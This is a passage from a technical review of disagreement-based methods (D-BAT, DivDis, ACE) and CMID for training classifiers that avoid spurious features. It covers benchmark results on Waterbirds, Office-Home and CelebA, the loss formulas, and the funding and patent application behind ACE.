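|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
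| ResNet50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet50, supervised | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ResNet50, self-supervised (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
| ViT-B/16, self-supervised (MAE) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT-B/16, self-supervised (DINO) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |

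The second-best network scores 10 to 21 points below the best, depending on the method and dataset. The supervised ResNet50 is best on Waterbirds-CC, and the supervised transformer is best on Office-Home. ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of which network will do best. The masked autoencoder ranks first on ImageNet after fine-tuning but is well behind the best network on both of these datasets.

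The two datasets support this conclusion to different degrees. On Office-Home, ERM alone ranges from 5.1% to 75.9% across the ten combinations, and D-BAT never changes the result by more than about six points. Most of the sensitivity there comes from ordinary training, as anyone who uses neural networks would expect. On Waterbirds-CC, the disagreement penalty can make a large difference, depending on the pretraining. D-BAT adds 44 points to ERM with the masked autoencoder but only half a point with MoCo-v2, even though MoCo-v2 gives the best ERM classifier. The first model's performance is therefore a poor predictor of how much a second model can improve on it.

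Some of the variation may come from the training settings. Benoit and colleagues used one learning rate for every network and tuned little besides the penalty weight and, for D-BAT, the length of training. With DINO pretraining, DivDis scores 45 points below ERM on Office-Home, which looks more like failed training than a head that chose the wrong feature. Small changes in procedure can also matter a lot. Lee and colleagues had reported 82.4% for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC with a supervised ResNet50, but the same kind of network scored 70.5% here. To compare the two methods on equal terms, Benoit and colleagues had switched off DivDis's data augmentation (random alterations to the training images) and used a different build of the dataset. The resulting 12-point drop is about as large as D-BAT's gap between the best and second-best networks.

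### Structured answers to the wrong question

A network could satisfy either penalty by giving arbitrary answers on the target data. To find out whether this happens, Benoit and colleagues used the agreement score, which measures how naturally a kind of network learns a given labelling. They labelled some images by the rule being tested, trained two networks on them from different random starting points, and checked how often the two agreed on unseen images. Both networks will extend the labels in the same way if the labels follow a pattern that suits that kind of network, but in different ways if the labels are arbitrary.

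On Waterbirds, the intended labelling had an agreement score of 0.84, and a partly random one scored 0.55. The second models from D-BAT and the better heads from DivDis scored between 0.86 and 0.91, with or without pretraining, so both methods had found rules at least as natural for the network as the intended one. But without pretraining, worst-group accuracy was only 25.3% for D-BAT and 28.9% for DivDis, compared with 59.1% and 81.3% with pretraining. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the agreement scores were again close to that of the intended labelling, but accuracy was at most 60.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

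In these experiments, a large network that fits the source labels also follows a consistent rule on other data, which narrows the earlier worry that it could give almost any answers there. But several such rules are available, and which one the second classifier learns instead of the spurious rule depends on its architecture and pretraining.

### Making either architecture fail

The best architecture can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a case in which D-BAT succeeds with an MLP and fails with a ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50. They then reversed the outcome by changing only the unlabelled images.

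The intended task was to separate five CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) from the other five. The researchers then needed two spurious rules, one that an MLP prefers to the intended task and one that a ResNet18 prefers. They took these from Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022), who in *Task Discovery* searched automatically for labellings of ordinary image collections with high agreement scores. Many such labellings match no category that a person would name. The construction had four steps:

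1. Pick one discovered labelling that suits the MLP better and another that suits the ResNet18 better, both with higher agreement scores than the intended task.
2. Use as source data only the images, about 12,000, on which both labellings and the intended one coincide. An MLP trained by ERM then follows the first labelling and a ResNet18 the second.
3. Train both networks on these images, and replace each labelling's answers on the remaining images with what its own network predicts.
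4. Select about 24,000 of the remaining images as target data, so that one labelling is always wrong on them and the other is right half the time.

Since the two networks start from different spurious rules, they face different mix rates on the same target images:

| Target images | Mix rate for the MLP | MLP accuracy | Mix rate for the ResNet18 | ResNet18 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP's rule always wrong | 1 | 89.2% | 0.5 | 56.7% |
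| ResNet18's rule always wrong | 0.5 | 55.4% | 1 | 77.0% |

Each network did well when D-BAT had that network's ideal mix rate and fell nearly to chance otherwise. Shifting the target data gradually from one selection to the other changed the accuracies roughly linearly. With a vision transformer in place of the MLP, the pattern was the same but weaker. The transformer scored 76.4% on its favourable images and 68.1% on the others, while the ResNet18 scored 79.0% and 58.1%.

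Benoit and colleagues compare this procedure to an adversarial attack, and the data it produces are not meant to resemble any that someone would collect. The third step also ties each spurious rule to the network's own predictions, so the result follows closely from the earlier mix-rate sweep. The result is useful in practice because it shows that a dataset has no single mix rate. On natural images with several spurious features, two networks may rely on different ones, and target data that suit one network may be of little use to the other. The experiment covers only D-BAT. The researchers expect DivDis to behave similarly but found it hard to design such a test for it.

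### Why a third model adds little

Training more models, in case the second picks up the wrong feature, did not come close to making up for the choice of network. Benoit and colleagues tried up to five models, using the second-best network for each method and dataset. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's best result stayed at 57.1%, because the third, fourth and fifth models each scored about 45%. DivDis varied between 48.4% and 51.7% with no clear trend. On Office-Home, extra models raised D-BAT's best result by 0.7 points and lowered that of DivDis by 2.8.

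The form of D-BAT's penalty suggests a reason. With two classes, three models cannot all contradict one another. Suppose the first two are certain of opposite answers for a gull in a forest. If the third gives "waterbird" a probability $p$, its penalty is proportional to $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. The penalty therefore pushes the third model towards indecision on the images that distinguish a model relying on the bird from one relying on the background. Where the first two agree, as they should about a gull over the sea, the penalty pushes the third away from their answer, which is usually right.

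DivDis does not have this problem, since three or more rules can be independent of one another. But its results on Waterbirds-CC got worse as the researchers increased the number of heads to 64. They tentatively attribute this to averaging the penalty over all pairs of heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so two identical heads that split the images evenly add only $0.69/2016$, or about 0.0003, to the average. They suggest penalising the most similar pair instead.

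Both datasets limit what we can conclude from these results. Waterbirds has one known spurious feature, so two models should be enough if training goes well, and Office-Home was not built to include one. On Lee and colleagues' images with four predictive parts, four heads learned several different features. Extra models may be useful when there are more features to find, but they did not make up for a network that was poorly suited to the task.

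### What a perfect choice leaves untested

Lee and colleagues use a few target labels to choose a head, while Benoit and colleagues assume an oracle that always picks the best model. This assumption makes their negative results stronger, because extra models can only help an oracle, and it still gained almost nothing from five. With more models, a user who has 16 labels would have more ways to choose wrongly.

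The positive results are less secure. With the supervised transformer on Office-Home, D-BAT's second model was 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the first. A user would need about 8,000 randomly chosen labels to guarantee a 95% chance of picking the better model, according to Lee and colleagues' formula. The formula is cautious and fewer labels would often be enough, but the study does not show how much of the gain would remain with a realistic number. It also does not test whether some mix rates or networks make the choice harder, for instance by producing two models that each rely on a blend of both features.

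Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, identify oracle selection and supervised pretraining on ImageNet as two ways in which information about the test data can leak into this kind of evaluation. Both apply here. The best results on both datasets come from networks pretrained on ImageNet's labels, which may have learned much of the core feature before the disagreement penalty pushed the second classifier to use it. This is no drawback for a user whose task resembles something in ImageNet, but it gives less reason to expect similar gains on, say, industrial or scientific images.

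### Newer pretrained models

All ten combinations date from 2021 or earlier. The closest later comparison, by Daniels and colleagues, still used a ResNet50 for images and BERT for text. The evidence on newer models is mostly indirect and comes from work that tries other remedies on Waterbirds with a complete correlation.

In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) tested three large pretrained models that had not been trained on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 31.5% for CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, 38.0% for the segmentation model SAM 3, and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts images and was told to ignore the background. Scale alone evidently does not remove the problem. Qwen3-VL still did about as well as DivDis with the best of the ten networks (70.5%), but worse than DivDis in the agreement-score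 test (81.3%). Both DivDis results relied on labelled source images, unlabelled target images and an oracle.

The EPFL study's own method cuts the birds out of the source photographs and pastes them onto other backgrounds. It reached 92.2% with an ordinary ResNet50, after someone had marked the birds in 287 images. This is a better result than D-BAT or DivDis obtained, for a spurious feature that is known and easy to separate from the object. The two disagreement methods remain relevant when the spurious feature is not known in advance.

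Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, studied how CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2 represent images as vectors, or lists of numbers. They compared the vector for an object on a background with the sum of the vectors for the object alone and the background alone. The similarity, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, against 0.72 to 0.75 for comparable supervised transformers. Without further training, both models had a worst-group accuracy of only about 51% on Waterbirds. Training them to give a bird the same vector on any background raised this above 90%, even when bird type and background were completely correlated in the labelled data used afterwards.

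If an image's vector is approximately the sum of a bird part and a background part, training a linear classifier on it resembles the four-quadrant task, with one direction for each feature. Both D-BAT and DivDis should then more easily find a classifier that uses the bird, and Proposition 1 suggests that the mix rate would determine which method does better. The comparison fails if the first classifier already uses both directions, which the earlier results for pretrained networks make likely.

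Making several models differ has helped with two quite different networks in a related setting. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) adapts copies of a classifier to unlabelled images as they arrive, while making the copies differ from each other. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, its best version improved on an existing single-model method by 3.2 points with a vision transformer and 2.5 points with a ResNet50. The photographs contain fog and similar damage rather than a spurious feature that fits every label, so the gains don't indicate which feature a second model would learn.

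Another line of work changes which features a network learns most easily, instead of searching through existing networks. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) learns a network's activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between its layers, separately for each dataset, and includes cases where a spurious feature misleads standard networks. For D-BAT and DivDis, the aim would be a network for which the core feature is the next easiest to learn after the spurious one. Finding such a network would still require some labelled examples on which the two features conflict.

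## ACE: disagreement on a chosen share of the unlabelled data

D-BAT and DivDis each have a mix rate built into their penalty, meaning the share of target examples where the core and spurious features conflict. The EPFL study found that D-BAT does best when every target image contradicts the spurious rule, and DivDis when about half of them do. Daniels and colleagues made the mix rate a setting in their method, ACE (algorithm for concept extraction). The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate, and training pushes two classifiers to disagree on that share of the target examples, without pushing them to disagree on the rest.

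### Which examples the heads must disagree on

ACE trains one network with two heads, as DivDis does, and both heads fit the same source labels. A target image has four possible pairs of answers, and in two of them the heads disagree. Let 0 stand for "landbird" and 1 for "waterbird", and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities from the two heads. Each training step then treats a target batch as follows:

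1. For every image, calculate the probability of the pair (0,1), which is $p_1(0)\,p_2(1)$, and of the pair (1,0), which is $p_1(1)\,p_2(0)$.
2. Select the images with the highest probability of (0,1), up to the bound for that pair, and do the same for (1,0).
3. Treat the selected pairs as if they were labels, and train each head towards its own half of the pair.

In the simplified form that Daniels and colleagues use for their proofs, the loss on a batch of $N$ images is

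$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{x \in T_{01}} \big(\log p_1(0) + \log p_2(1)\big) + \sum_{x \in T_{10}} \big(\log p_1(1) + \log p_2(0)\big)\right],$$

where $T_{01}$ and $T_{10}$ are the two sets of selected images. If $\bar r_{01}$ is the bound for the pair (0,1), then $T_{01}$ contains $N\bar r_{01}$ images, rounded down. The full objective adds this loss, times a weight, to the ordinary source loss of both heads.

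Take a batch of 100 target images and a bound of 0.1, split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement. ACE selects the five images with the highest probability of (0,1) and trains the first head towards "landbird" and the second towards "waterbird" on them. It selects five more for (1,0) and trains the heads the other way round. The other 90 images contribute nothing. The table shows three images from such a batch at a point in training when the first head leans towards the background and the second towards the bird:

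| Image | "Waterbird" according to head 1 | "Waterbird" according to head 2 | Probability of (0,1) | Probability of (1,0) | ACE's loss | D-BAT's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull in a forest | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.87 if selected | 0.62 |
| Sparrow at sea | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.72 if selected | 0.55 |
| Gull at sea | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0, not selected | 3.02 |

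D-BAT's loss is largest on the image of the gull at sea, which both heads classify correctly. ACE leaves that image out of its disagreement loss and uses only the two images where the heads have begun to differ.

ACE selects examples using the heads' own predictions, so it is a form of self-training, in which a model is trained on its own most confident predictions. Self-training can reinforce early mistakes. If the heads first differ in how they respond to the photographs' brightness, ACE will select bright and dark photographs and widen that difference. A common precaution is to phase in the extra loss slowly. Daniels and colleagues similarly start the bound at zero and raise it after every pass through the data.

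An even split between the two kinds of disagreement doesn't suit every dataset. In the Waterbirds target data, about 40% of the images show landbirds on water but only about 10% show waterbirds on land. A total bound of 0.5 split evenly would require 25% of each, so ACE would have to produce the second kind of disagreement on images that don't show waterbirds on land. The researchers therefore use a version that combines the two kinds under a single bound for unbalanced datasets. The choice has a large effect on accuracy. Separate bounds did better on the balanced datasets and the combined bound on the unbalanced ones, so a user needs some idea of how the conflicting examples divide between the two kinds, as well as how many there are. If disagreement can only go one way, as in the paper's test on tampered measurements, the user can leave out the other kind.

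### Three arguments for the method

**Boundaries in sparse regions.** Self-training usually assumes that examples of one class lie close together and that few lie in the gaps between classes (the cluster assumption). ACE's loss is low only if both heads are confident about the selected images. A boundary through the middle of the gulls in forests leaves many of them with probabilities near 0.5, while one in the gap between gulls and sparrows leaves few. In the EPFL study's square, the sequential version of DivDis learned a diagonal boundary when all the target points lay in the two disputed quadrants. ACE would penalise that diagonal if the bound covered all of those points, because half of them would be on the wrong side.

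The argument is weaker when the bound is low, because ACE then selects only the images on which the heads already disagree most confidently. The undecided images near the boundary drop out of the loss, so training can affect them only indirectly, through the network's tendency to treat similar images alike. The toy dataset in the ACE paper also suits the argument unusually well, because Daniels and colleagues replaced the evenly spread points of the DivDis version with four very tight clusters.

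Pagliardini and colleagues trained their models one after the other because joint training was unstable. Daniels and colleagues argue that ACE does not have this problem, and the form of its loss helps to explain why. On a selected image, the loss is a sum of two separate logarithms, so the gradient for one head does not depend on how confident the other is. D-BAT instead takes the logarithm of a joint probability, so neither model receives a gradient from this loss when both are undecided about an image.

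Joint training matters most when the first model would otherwise learn a blend of both features. A sequential method freezes the first model, so the second has to disagree with that blend. With joint training, both heads can keep changing, so one can stop relying on the bird while the other stops relying on the background. However, the selection of images depends on both heads, and a poor early selection can push them toward the wrong features.

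**A loss that the correct pair minimises.** Suppose one head follows the core feature perfectly and the other the spurious feature, both with complete certainty. Daniels and colleagues ask when this pair attains the lowest possible value of each method's penalty:

| Method | Condition for the correct pair to minimise the penalty |
|---|---|
| D-BAT | The mix rate is exactly 1 |
| DivDis | The mix rate is exactly $p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are now the overall shares of each answer |
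| ACE | The bound for each kind of disagreement is no higher than its true share |

For D-BAT, the penalty is zero only if the two models disagree on every target example. For DivDis, it is zero only if their answers are independent, in which case the formula gives the expected rate of disagreement. For ACE, it is zero if the correct pair disagrees on at least the chosen share of target examples. A bound of 0.1 therefore allows any mix rate from 10% to 100%, whereas each of the other methods allows only one value.

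The disagreement rate that DivDis favours is 50% when the labels are balanced, but it can be quite different when they are not. In the CelebA target data with a mix rate of 1, 98% of the people have dark hair and 2% are men, so independent answers would disagree 96% of the time. The correct pair disagrees on every image, yet its mutual information is only about 0.1, compared with a maximum of 0.69. DivDis and D-BAT would therefore favour nearly the same pair. If the EPFL study's target data were similarly unbalanced, this could explain why the sequential version of DivDis did as well as D-BAT on CelebA at a mix rate of 1.

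Daniels and colleagues call their condition "necessary but not sufficient". In ordinary training, for example, the correct pair minimises the source loss at every mix rate, but so do two identical background classifiers. ACE rules out the identical pair, but a low bound rules out little else. If the true mix rate is 50% and the bound is 0.1, a background classifier could be paired with one that follows the background everywhere except for gulls among bamboo. The penalty would be zero if those gulls and a few sparrows were enough to meet the bound. A higher bound excludes more such pairs but is more likely to exceed the true rate.

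The condition may also make D-BAT look worse than it is. It requires the fully certain correct pair to be the exact minimum, but the minimum can give the right answers even when it is a different pair. By the earlier calculation for two binary features, a second D-BAT model at a mix rate of 50% gives the correct label for a gull at sea a probability of $1/(1 + \alpha/2)$. With $\alpha = 0.15$, the weight Daniels and colleagues used on Waterbirds-CC, this is 93%, so the optimal model is less certain than it should be but still gives the right answer.

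ACE's proof also departs from practice, because it treats the target data as one fixed set while training uses small random batches. If the true mix rate is 10%, split evenly between the two kinds, a batch of 100 contains on average five images of each kind, but 44% of batches contain fewer than five of a given kind. ACE still fills its quota of five, using images on which the heads ought to agree. At a true mix rate of 20%, only about 2% of batches fall short. The bound should therefore be comfortably below the true rate, especially with small batches. The experiments used batches of 64 target examples for images and text.

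### Six datasets at five mix rates

The main experiment used true mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, with the label and the spurious feature completely correlated in the source data. The toy clusters and the two dominoes datasets, one with clothing and one with vehicles, were simple and balanced. The other datasets were Waterbirds-CC, a version of CelebA in which the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender, and a two-class version of MultiNLI that merges entailment with neutral. The experiment used ResNet50 for images and BERT for text. Daniels and colleagues ran ACE with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5, without changing the bound to fit the data, and measured how well the two heads together recovered both features, relative to ERM.

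ACE outperformed both older methods when its bound was valid and reasonably close to the true mix rate. With a bound of 0.5, it does poorly at mix rates of 0.1 and 0.25 because the bound is too high and ACE has to label many ordinary images as disagreements. A bound of 0.1 is valid at every mix rate tested, but at higher mix rates it requires only a fraction of the disagreement that the correct rules would produce, and ACE loses its advantage. D-BAT and DivDis also got worse as the mix rate moved away from the values in the table of conditions.

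Raising the bound gradually made a substantial difference for the 0.5 setting at low mix rates but only a modest one for the 0.1 setting. A run that ends at 0.5 passes through lower bounds first, and the heads may learn the right features then. This would help explain why ACE with a bound of 0.5 had roughly the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI across the whole range of mix rates, including those at which the bound was false. The theory doesn't predict that result.

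Surprisingly, DivDis recovered the core feature more accurately than the spurious one on Waterbirds and CelebA, although ERM tends to rely on the spurious one and the DivDis loss favours neither. Evidently, two heads can divide the features unevenly, so that one learns a single feature while the other still mixes both.

The comparison is less fair to D-BAT than to the other methods. D-BAT needs two separate networks, so each got half the batch size and half the training time. The researchers also chose the penalty weights on each dataset's default target data, where the mix rate is typically close to 0.5, and kept them for the whole sweep. They report that the best weights varied little between mix rates in early trials, but they chose each weight using a validation loss that they consider well founded for ACE and not for D-BAT. The sweep is good evidence that the mix rate matters for all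 three methods, but weaker evidence of how far a carefully tuned D-BAT would fall behind.

### Ordinary Waterbirds

Daniels and colleagues ran a separate test on the original Waterbirds, where 5% of the source images break the correlation. They kept the settings from Waterbirds-CC but held ACE's bound constant. The table gives accuracy on the test images. "Background" is a head's accuracy at predicting land or water. The last two columns are from runs where the second head learned from background labels instead of bird labels.

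| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group | Bird, average, with background labels | Bird, worst group, with background labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% | not tested | not tested |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% | 89.6% | 50.3% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% | 91.7% | 66.9% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% | 87.9% | 54.3% |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% | 92.5% | 75.6% |

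ACE beat DivDis by 3.2 points in worst-group accuracy, but the DivDis results varied by about 8 points between runs. The paper describes ACE's figure as substantially higher in the text and as comparable in the caption, which is closer to what the numbers support. The two methods differ more clearly in how accurately their second heads predict the background. With bird labels alone, ACE produced one head that follows the bird and another that follows the background with 90.7% accuracy. The second DivDis head reached only 72.9%, so it still mixed the two features.

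ACE's success here depends heavily on the bound. The better setting, 0.5, exactly matches the true mix rate of the target data. With a bound of 0.1, which a cautious user might choose because it is sure to hold, worst-group accuracy was 53.9%, hardly above ERM and far more variable than with the higher bound.

None of these worst-group results is high for this dataset. Lee and colleagues reported 81.0% or 85.6% for DivDis, depending on how they tuned it, and the methods that use the exceptions in the source data do at least as well. Part of the difference arises because Daniels and colleagues trained for only five passes through the data and tuned the settings without any target labels. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than any one method's score.

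### Why did D-BAT do so badly?

In its own paper, D-BAT had an average accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds, against 86.0% for ERM. Here it scored 60.2%, almost 25 points below ERM, and the result varied by about 19 points between runs.

Model selection probably accounts for much of this. Pagliardini and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data with a penalty weight of 0.0001, which they had chosen by accuracy on labelled validation images from the target distribution. The ACE comparison used a weight of 0.15, 1,500 times larger, chosen by a search without target labels on the completely correlated version of the data. Daniels and colleagues then chose among saved versions of the model by accuracy on held-out source images. They had first tried validation loss, which they used for the other methods, but this gave extremely poor results because D-BAT could lower the loss by disagreeing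 more.

Disagreement can also help less on this dataset, because the first model does not rely on the background alone. We can estimate how much it does from the ERM figures in the table. When a bird is on its usual background, a classifier's answer is right about both the bird and the background or about neither, and when the background is unusual, it is right about exactly one of them. If each kind makes up half the test images, ERM correctly classifies $84.7 + 63.1 - 50 = 97.8\%$ of the birds on usual backgrounds. To average 84.7% overall, it must also correctly classify 72% of those on unusual backgrounds.

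D-BAT's penalty pushes the second model away from all those correct answers. A model that contradicted such a classifier on every bird with an unusual background would classify only 28% of them correctly. Pagliardini and colleagues had themselves warned that too strong a penalty can force the second model into errors when the first already does well on the target data, and they recommend a smaller weight in that case.

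The two papers also seem to report different measures. Pagliardini and colleagues report the accuracy of the better model, which should rarely fall far below ERM's because D-BAT keeps its ERM classifier as one of the two. An average of 60.2% probably means that Daniels and colleagues treated the models as a pair, matching one to the background and the other to the bird. This is a sensible way to measure whether a method separates the features, but it is less useful for judging the result for a user who has a few target labels and can keep the first model.

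Training D-BAT's first model to predict the background from labels removed most of the problem, raising the second model's average accuracy on birds from 60.2% to 89.6%. This supports the researchers' explanation, because a first model that has learned the background well disagrees with the bird labels on the images where bird and background don't match. Even so, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 50.3%, no better than ERM's. For DivDis, the labels raised accuracy on the background from 72.9% to 92.4% but did not improve worst-group accuracy on birds. ACE with the higher bound gained about five points in worst-group accuracy, less than the variation between runs. Someone who has background labels also already knows what the spurious feature is and could use a method designed for that situation.

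### Choosing settings without target labels

Daniels and colleagues dispute Lee and colleagues' suggestion that source data are enough to tune DivDis, at least when the spurious correlation is complete. On five datasets, they measured how the loss on held-out source data correlated with test error. The two were almost uncorrelated for DivDis and negatively correlated for ACE, so the ACE models that fitted the source data best tended to do worse on the test data. Source loss was a good guide to test error only for D-BAT, presumably because a high source loss is a sign that the penalty has begun to override the labels.

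The paper's alternative is the total validation loss, which adds the ordinary loss on held-out source examples to the disagreement loss on held-out target examples. It requires no target labels. For ACE, it tracked test accuracy almost perfectly. For the other two methods, it worked when the mix rate matched the method's assumption and less well otherwise.

ACE's validation loss can also help to choose the bound. The loss is an average over the selected examples, so it should stay about the same as the bound rises, until the genuine disagreements run out. Suppose that 100 target images contain five gulls in forests and five sparrows at sea, and that both heads always give their answer a probability of 0.99. At a bound of 0.1, ACE selects only genuine disagreements, and each has a loss of 0.02. At a bound of 0.3, it selects 15 images for each kind of disagreement, but the heads rightly agree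 on ten of them. Each of those ten has a loss of 4.6, which raises the average to 3.1. A user can therefore train ACE with a range of bounds and keep the highest one before the loss jumps.

Daniels and colleagues tried this on four image datasets, varying both the total bound and the smaller of the two separate bounds. The jump was easy to see on the two dominoes datasets and less distinct on Waterbirds and CelebA. Where it was less distinct, they needed a threshold, which they chose knowing the true mix rates and the test results. They describe this threshold as ad hoc. The paper defines it as the 20th percentile of the validation loss in one place and as 20% of the loss's range in another, and these can select different bounds. Applying the procedure uses no target labels, but designing it did, and nobody has yet shown that the same threshold works on other data. The procedure also requires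 many training runs.

A more serious problem is that the heads can disagree over irrelevant features. Daniels and colleagues list this as one of two fundamental limitations, along with the choice of bound. If the target photographs are sharper than the source photographs, as in the earlier example, one head can reach any required share of disagreement by reversing its answers on the sharpest target photographs.

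This would also lead the user to choose too high a bound. The loss would stay flat well past the true mix rate, because the heads could keep disagreeing easily on sharp photographs. A low validation loss shows that the heads can disagree confidently on the required share of images, but not why they disagree. The near-perfect correlation with test accuracy comes from datasets whose source and target images differ mainly in how often the two features conflict, so it may not hold for data from a different camera or hospital.

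The researchers suggest using a method from domain adaptation, such as penalising the distance between the network's representations of source and target data. This would make it harder to tell sharp photographs from blurred ones. But when the correlation is complete, gulls in forests appear only in the target data, so a penalty that forced the two sets of representations to match might also erase the difference that ACE relies on.

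### Funding and the patent application

Aligned AI, an Oxford company, and a grant from the US National Institute on Aging helped fund the ACE paper. Two of the paper's authors, Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, founded Aligned AI. Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the company had raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million and was seeking a patent on ACE. The article appeared two years before the paper and covered an earlier test on a video game.

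The US application dates from April 2023 and claims priority from a provisional filing in April 2022, two months after the D-BAT and DivDis papers appeared. According to Prosecution Insights' page tracking the application, *Systems and Methods for Improved Training of Machine Learning Models*, the main claim covers rewarding parts of a model for disagreeing on a subset of the unlabelled examples. A narrower claim specifies the subset on which they disagree most. A patent examiner rejected all 20 claims as obvious in a first, non-final decision. The examiner cited earlier patent documents on factory inspection, image representations and speech recognition, and did not rely on D-BAT or DivDis.

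The company has a financial interest in ACE doing better than those two methods, and its founders helped run the comparison. The paper discloses several choices that favoured ACE, including the threshold and the weaker case for D-BAT's tuning. An independent comparison would be most useful on data where the mix rate is not known in advance, because ACE's best result on Waterbirds used a bound equal to the true rate.

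## Independence from a deliberately simple model, using labelled data alone

D-BAT, DivDis and ACE all need unlabelled images on which the core and spurious features conflict. Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, do without them. Their method, CMID (conditional mutual information debiasing), trains two models on the same labelled data:

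1. Train a small network by ERM and keep it fixed. For Waterbirds, it has only two convolutional layers.
2. Train a full-sized network on the same labels, with a penalty on the information its answers share with the small network's answers once the true label is known.

The small network should be too weak to recognise birds, so it should learn the background. The penalty then discourages the large network from using the background.

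### Why the penalty takes the label into account

Let $M$ be the main model's answer, $S$ the simple model's answer and $Y$ the label. Their conditional mutual information is

$$I(M;S\mid Y)=\sum_y p(y)\sum_{m,s}p(m,s\mid y)\,\ln\frac{p(m,s\mid y)}{p(m\mid y)\,p(s\mid y)}.$$

This is the quantity DivDis penalises, but calculated separately for waterbirds and landbirds and then averaged. CMID multiplies it by a weight $\lambda$ and adds it to the ordinary source loss.

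If the penalty were not computed separately for each label, it would penalize the main model for correct predictions. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and the background matches the label on 95% of the training images. A perfect bird classifier and a background classifier have an ordinary mutual information of 0.49, out of a possible 0.69. A main model that shared no information with the background classifier could be right on at most 55% of the images. DivDis avoids this problem by measuring mutual information on target data, where the background need not match the bird.

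Now take 400 training images of waterbirds, 380 on water and 20 on land, and a simple model that classifies by background:

| Main model | Both answer "waterbird" | Only the main model does | Only the simple model does | Neither does | Information shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the simple model | 380 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Recognises every bird | 380 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognises 95% of birds on either background | 361 | 19 | 19 | 1 | 0 |

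The main model can make mistakes without being penalized, as long as they are unrelated to the simple model's mistakes. All the information in the first row comes from the 20 waterbirds on land, because they are the only ones for which the simple model gives a different answer. CMID therefore depends on exceptions to the spurious correlation, as do methods that give extra weight to the first model's errors.

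Without those 20 images, the correlation is complete:

| Main model | Both answer "waterbird" | Any other combination | Information shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the background | 380 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses only the bird | 380 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses both | 380 | 0 | 0 |

Every model that fits the labels now gives the same answer for every waterbird. As with DivDis, constant answers share no information, so the penalty is zero whichever feature the main model uses.

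### Estimating the penalty in a batch

Gradient descent cannot use hard answers because they stay the same until a probability crosses 0.5. Vasudeva and colleagues replace them with a steep curve, $\sigma(12.5\,(p-0.5))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The curve turns a probability of 0.6 into 0.78 and one of 0.9 into 0.993. For each image, they multiply the two models' softened answers, then average the products over the images in the batch with the same label. These averages are the joint shares $p(m,s\mid y)$.

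The estimate is unreliable when exceptions are rare. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 waterbirds on land. The main model uses batches of 128, and about 22% of random batches of that size contain no waterbirds on land.

Softened answers leave a faint signal even when the correlation is complete, because a model is more confident about some images than others. For example, if both models give half the waterbirds a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.99, the estimated information is less than a millionth, compared with 0.20 for the copying model above. Most of the signal must come from examples near the boundary between the classes.

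Vasudeva and colleagues tested this case on synthetic data from Shah and colleagues in which a simple one-piece feature and a five-band feature both predict every label. They needed a penalty weight of 3,000, compared with 0.5 to 75 on their image, text and census datasets. The main model then used both features and left a wider margin around its boundary, while ERM used only the simple feature. This is an improvement, but a model that still uses the simple feature can fail when that feature's relation to the label reverses. With suitable target data, D-BAT aims to train a second model that doesn't use the simple feature.

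### What the theory guarantees

In the paper's main theorem, each example has $d$ core features, all noisy versions of the label, and one spurious feature that usually follows it. The models are linear, and the simple model may use only one feature. When the spurious feature is the most informative one, the simple model picks it. The main model then minimises its squared error, subject to a limit of $\tfrac12\ln(1+c^2)$ on the information it shares with the simple model. If the ERM solution would exceed this limit, the weights satisfy

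$$\frac{|w_{\text{core}}|}{|w_{\text{spurious}}|}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{spurious}}}{c\sqrt{d}\,\sigma_{\text{core}}},$$

where the $\sigma$s are the noise levels. With one core feature, equal noise and $c=0.1$, the core weight is ten times the spurious one. As $c$ approaches zero, the spurious weight disappears.

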